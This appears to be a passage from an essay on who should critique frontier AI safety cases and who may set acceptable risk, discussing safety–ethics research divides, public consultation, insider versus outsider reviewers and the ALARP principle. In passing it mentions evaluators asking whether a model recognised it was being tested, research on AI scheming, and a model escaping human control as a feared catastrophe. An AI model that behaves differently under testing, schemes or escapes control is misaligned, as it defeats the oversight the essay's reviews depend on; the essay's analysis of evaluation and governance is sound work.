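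By Longino's standard, the arguments about scale and about people alive today are proper answers, because Gebru could dispute them. The comment about her way of reasoning is closer to boundary-work, since it gives readers an excuse to ignore whatever she says next. These were individuals' comments about priorities, not a developer's defence of a safety case, but a developer could similarly dismiss an ethics researcher by saying that bias is not a safety question.

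In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe ethics researchers' complaint that speculation about unlikely disasters takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. They also describe safety researchers' complaint that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

To measure the split, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 about AI safety or ethics. About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. These figures overstate the division, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety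 work appears, and people who never write together may still read and answer each other.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety broadened to include subjects such as technical AI governance in response to critics who said its focus on technology had pushed complex social effects aside. This change in the research field does not by itself broaden safety cases.

A developer can reasonably write a safety case about catastrophes alone, because a document that covered every possible harm might examine none of them well. The developer should then claim only that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, without calling the model safe, and say where it assesses other harms. An ethics researcher who finds no such assessment has identified a gap in the decision to release the model, even if every argument in the safety case is sound.

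### People who live with the results

People who use or are subject to AI systems sometimes notice problems before experts do. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, argue that closeness to harm is a form of expertise. They ask who is near enough to recognise a harm early, whom institutions believe, and when those people can change or stop the system. In their experience, institutions often dismiss early warnings as anecdotes until the harm has spread.

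Measure, an organisation led by Jameila Styles, worked with the city of Austin, Texas, to consult roughly 409 residents at five meetings in 2025 and 2026. Measure published the residents' views in policy briefs, which it says directly informed recommendations on the city's use of AI. This shows that such consultation is feasible. It is weaker evidence that consultation improves decisions, because the essay describing the work comes from people involved in it and does not identify a decision that the city changed.

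The sheep farmers are a good precedent for harms that people have already experienced. Someone wrongly refused benefits by an automated system may know about a fault that its designers missed. Nobody has comparable experience of a model escaping human control or helping to start a pandemic. People who would suffer in such a disaster still have a claim to influence the decision because they are exposed to the risk, even though they have no special knowledge of it.

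### The case for keeping the circle small

Few people can judge evidence about frontier models, and checking an unknown critic takes time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer it is "just so much easier" to work with people he already knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. A developer may train and release a new model in that time. Peer review in computer science also has other problems, including overworked reviewers who hand the task to ChatGPT.

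The AI safety field's insularity, which some academics complain about, also exists partly because academics ignored the field first. Until recently, most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. People who took the risk seriously had to find their own donors and create their own places to publish.

Including more critics also does not settle who is right. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) gives the example of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who drew on the views of a few dissenting scientists when he publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS. Levisohn argues that, on Longino's account of objectivity, mainstream researchers became less objective when they excluded these dissenters, even though the dissenters were wrong and their advice endangered lives. He favours inclusion but thinks it cannot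 replace evidence.

Collins himself came to deny specialist status to anyone outside the scientific community, according to a reviewer of his 2014 book quoted in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. Such a rule would protect a field from cranks, but it works badly for AI safety cases, because no single community has all the relevant knowledge. Feakins and colleagues, for example, found that AI researchers who specialize in safety had misread basic military safety practice.

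These are good reasons for a developer to choose carefully whom it admits to its offices and whose objections it examines at length, but not to judge an objection by who made it. A reader can usually tell within minutes whether a critic has named a specific claim in the safety case and given a reason to doubt it. Vague complaints need no long answer, whoever makes them.

### Better critics or blinder ones?

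A shared background helps with some questions. A safety engineer new to AI might not have thought to ask Anthropic, as METR did, about training pressure on the chain of thought. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic repeatedly, so belonging to the same community does not make evaluators defer to developers.

METR's main disagreements with Anthropic concerned evidence, such as whether the model recognised when it was being tested and whether a survey measured its abilities. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, which included a veteran of nuclear safety, asked more basic questions about what counted as severe harm and which system the case covered. This fits the idea that insiders are better at examining evidence and outsiders are better at questioning a safety case's definitions and scope. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups reviewed different companies'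 documents under different conditions.

Transformer reports that some researchers have a similar worry about research on scheming. They compare it with ape-language studies from about 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. They fear that a close-knit group that expects AI to turn against people may also overinterpret its experiments. Shared beliefs could therefore make evaluators too harsh on a developer as well as too lenient.

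A critic from outside AI safety can add more to a review than a more skilled critic from inside the field, because the outsider may not share the field's assumptions. Suppose an AI safety researcher misses 30 percent of the serious flaws in safety cases, 20 percent because of assumptions that everyone in the field shares and 10 percent because of individual mistakes. A second researcher with the same background and skill would also miss the 20 percent hidden by shared assumptions, so the pair would still miss about 21 percent. If the second reviewer were instead a safety engineer who misses half of all flaws, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the pair would miss only 15 percent.

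The numbers are invented, and outsiders' mistakes are rarely so independent. The advantage would also disappear if the engineer knew too little about AI to understand the safety case. Outside critics therefore need some interactional expertise, and developers can help by explaining technical terms and answering basic questions.

Developers can also learn from other fields without answering every critic separately. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends comparing a safety case with established knowledge from outside the project and explaining any surprising difference. If engineers normally list hazards first and a developer does not, the developer would have to explain why, and one good explanation could answer critics throughout the profession. The paper counts this comparison among the most valuable additions to current practice,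 although its authors have tried their method on only two scenarios.

### Who may set the acceptable risk

Lari places disputes about the goal of a safety case on a second level of discussion. These disputes require a different kind of authority from disputes about evidence. The table shows how this distinction applies to model M.

| Question about M | Whose knowledge helps? | Who should settle it? |
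|---|---|---|
| Could M hide an unfamiliar kind of flaw? | AI researchers and security specialists | Whoever has the best evidence |
| Does the case leave out a hazard? | Safety engineers, staff who use M, and customers | A reviewer independent of the team that wrote it |
| How serious is a day-long outage? | Customers, such as a hospital that relies on the service | People who would bear the harm, or someone who represents them |
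| How likely may such an outage be? | AI researchers can estimate the likelihood, but not what is tolerable | The same people, after hearing the estimate and the benefits |

Safety engineering also requires this kind of judgement. British regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $5 million and lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in 10,000. The testing would prevent an average loss of $1 million, so it would cost five times as much as it saves. An engineer can calculate that ratio, but whether it is grossly disproportionate depends on how much protection people think they are owed.

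The principle is even harder to apply to human extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of this harm appears to be infinite, and they suggest that the principle helps with this problem. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in its likelihood, and the developer could never stop testing. Somebody has to choose a limit, because it can't be derived from an engineering formula.

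In safety engineering, the risk owner who accepts the remaining risk usually works for the company, but in established industries the company must also comply with laws and standards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks comparable standards. If developers adopted the engineers' method without outside rules, their own executives would still decide how much danger other people should accept.

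Developers can also hide this choice by presenting it as a technical one. According to STS Infrastructures, a website for social research on science, later researchers used Gieryn's idea to study how scientists and regulators separate scientific tasks from political ones. A developer that says "Our tests show that the risk is acceptable" combines the two, because tests can help to show how large a risk is, but accepting it on behalf of other people is a political decision.

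A frontier model may affect billions of people, so its developer can't consult them all. Elected governments are the most obvious substitute, but a single government can't speak for people in other countries, and it may care more about winning a technological race than about safety. Officials could use public meetings like those in Austin to learn which harms residents fear most. They would also need to hear from people who could benefit from a new model, such as patients waiting for a treatment, because delay can cause harm too.

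Until a government sets a limit on risk, a developer could at least publish its own before testing the model. The developer would state which harms it counts, how likely a harm it would accept, and who in the company accepted that likelihood. People who know nothing about machine learning could then object to the limit while the developer could still change it.
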